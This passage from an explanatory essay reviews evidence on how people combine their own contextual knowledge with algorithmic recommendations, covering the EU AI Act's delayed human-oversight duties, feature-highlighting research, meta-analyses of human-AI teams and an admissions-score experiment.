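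None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for products other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. A type of system that is lawfully on the market before its deadline can generally stay on sale without meeting them unless its design changes significantly. Some hospitals and employers may therefore spend years using software that was designed without Article 14 in mind.

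### Showing people what matters

If operators often miss the deciding fact, designers can try to show it to them. The simplest way is to give the software the nurse's notes as well as the test results, and let it change its recommendation. But the medication reviews showed that having the information isn't always enough, since the model misread prescriptions that its own instructions explained.

In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) propose that the software search the whole record and show the person a few facts that matter in the particular case, without making a recommendation. A hospital's software might highlight Mrs Hart's eyesight and the news about her daughter, and show another patient's doctor a kidney test instead. The doctor then reasons from these facts, with no suggested answer to accept. The facts are also real entries in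 the record, whereas a language model's summary may include invented ones.

It is hard to predict how a reader will interpret what the software leaves out. Guo and Spiess distinguish a "naive" reader, who takes the highlighted facts at face value, from a "sophisticated" one, who also considers why the software chose them. In an invented group of 100 elderly patients on insulin, ten have lost the person who gave their injections. Nurses have recorded this for six of the ten, and the software highlights it whenever it is recorded. A doctor looking at one of the other 94 patients sees no such highlight, although four of those patients have also lost that person.

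| How the doctor treats the missing highlight | Estimated chance that nobody gives the injections |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 10% |
| Assumes the software would have known | 0% |
| Allows for gaps in the notes | 4 in 94, or about 4% |

The naive doctor worries somewhat too much and asks a few unnecessary questions. The doctor in the second row is the dangerous one. That doctor's reasoning would be correct in Guo and Spiess's basic model, where the software has all the information that determines whether a decision is good, but hospital software lacks some of that information.

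Guo and Spiess also recommend designing for naive readers, but for different reasons. Working out the best highlights for sophisticated readers can be computationally intractable, and highlights chosen for them can be arbitrarily bad for naive ones. A simple method that adds facts one at a time, according to how much each helps, does well for naive readers. They tested it on data from about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul. With up to ten facts highlighted per home, choosing them separately for each home cut the simulated reader's loss by more than half compared with highlighting the same facts for every home. Showing ten chosen facts also worked better than showing all 43, because a true fact can mislead a reader whose general understanding of houses is too simple.

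No real people took part in that exercise. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) provides some experimental support for the broader idea. Participants in an online experiment each made 25 decisions about hiring imaginary applicants, with help from one of several recommendation algorithms. They did best with an algorithm that assumed people follow advice only when they are unsure. Participants who used it achieved complementarity, doing better than people without help and better than any of the algorithms alone, though a manager hiring real colleagues may behave differently.

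Woods and Hollnagel would object that a larger record is still only a model of the world, and that software can't highlight what the record leaves out, such as what the daughter told a neighbour. Guo and Spiess discuss private information as an extension to their model, and can reply that highlighting at least lets the doctor use such information. A doctor who reads that Mrs Hart can no longer see her insulin pen may wonder who helps her, even if the software can't provide the answer.

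### What the pooled experiments show

Experiments that measure people alone, software alone and the two together can test part of this dispute. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 of them. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, mostly language models, using almost entirely different studies. Both report Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average results divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. A positive value means the combination did better.

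| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

Software usually helps people, but on average an organisation would have got better results by using either the people or the software alone, whichever was better. All four differences were statistically significant. Results varied widely between studies, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular hospital or court.

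The 2024 analysis also split the results by whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination outperformed both (+0.46), but when the AI did better, adding people reduced accuracy (−0.54). In one set of experiments, people sorting photographs of birds were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

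The hotel result fits the pattern Meehl described. But these averages are weaker evidence about context than they look, because the person and the AI in such experiments often work from the same photograph or review. The 2024 analysis does not report comparing experiments by whether the person had information the AI lacked. The loss is therefore mainly evidence that people combine two opinions badly, and it provides little evidence about what happens when a doctor knows about the daughter.

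The 2026 analysis gives some support to Bainbridge and Green's emphasis on how employers arrange the work. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments with a division of labour planned in advance, so it could not settle the matter. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people alone in the 2026 analysis, but made no significant difference in the 2024 one. These comparisons are exploratory, and studies that divide the work may differ from the others in many ways.

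AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. The main result resembles the one from 2024, which is reassuring, but the details need independent checking.

### Admissions officers and two different scores

Laboratory participants may defer to software more than professionals do. Lee and colleagues tested this at a selective American university, which used a score from 1 to 10 to help admissions officers decide which applications needed attention. They built two models of similar accuracy, trained on slightly different years of past applications. For each of 19,545 applicants, the officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

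The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants (73%). If officers followed the score, these applicants should have been admitted more often when officers happened to see the higher one. About 4.4% were admitted when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = 0.21), and it did not grow steadily with the gap between the scores.

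Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw. The data rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point, but so few of these applicants were admitted that one point is a large difference. At the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, the higher score would have raised an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter.

The experiment is good evidence that people don't always defer to a number on a screen, but not that the officers corrected the software. They may have ignored the score altogether or read small differences as noise, and the researchers can't tell which. The officers had recommendation letters that the models lacked, but nobody can say whether their decisions were right, since a university has no agreed measure of a correct admission. The score was also only a guide to which files to read first, whereas a judge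 in the bail study saw a recommendation to release or detain.

### Where the views part

The four views disagree first about how often useful contextual information exists. Woods and Hollnagel expect it wherever software is used in the real world, while Meehl expected it rarely. The evidence from the cases varies by task. Emergency doctors knew something about bleeding patients that the standard score didn't include, and an actor's lost job determined the right treatment because the researchers had written the case that way. Radiologists gained less than one percentage point from the patient's history. Contextual information probably matters most where success depends on what the patient does at home, and least where nearly all the evidence is in one image.

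They also disagree about whether operators notice that a fact matters. The evidence is discouraging for relying on operators without changing their work. Doctors followed up only about half of the clues to a patient's circumstances, and the pilots who chose the poor route through Texas had the weather map in front of them. Staff in Allegheny County did better, and looked up the family's history themselves instead of starting from the score. This fits Bainbridge's view, although nobody has randomly assigned screeners to see the score first or last.

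The evidence for Meehl and Dawes is strongest on the third question, whether operators correctly combine what they know with the software's advice. The radiologists counted the same evidence twice, and most of the bail judges released riskier people than they would have if they had followed the score. A formula could combine the two instead, as one did for the X-rays, but somebody would still have to override it in a case like Meehl's broken leg.

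The last disagreement is about time and authority. Waymo's remote staff could have answered any one of the questions about dark traffic lights, but not hundreds within the hour. But the doctors who noticed a patient's circumstances took no longer than those who didn't, so extra time alone may not help. The views differ more sharply on authority. Allegheny County requires approval to dismiss high-scoring reports. Woods, Green and Elish would say this rule leaves a person responsible without being free to act on what she knows. Meehl's followers would call it a sensible filter against "broken leg" exceptions that aren't real. Who is right depends on whether the dismissals that the rule prevents would mostly have been mistakes, and the county has not published a test of that.
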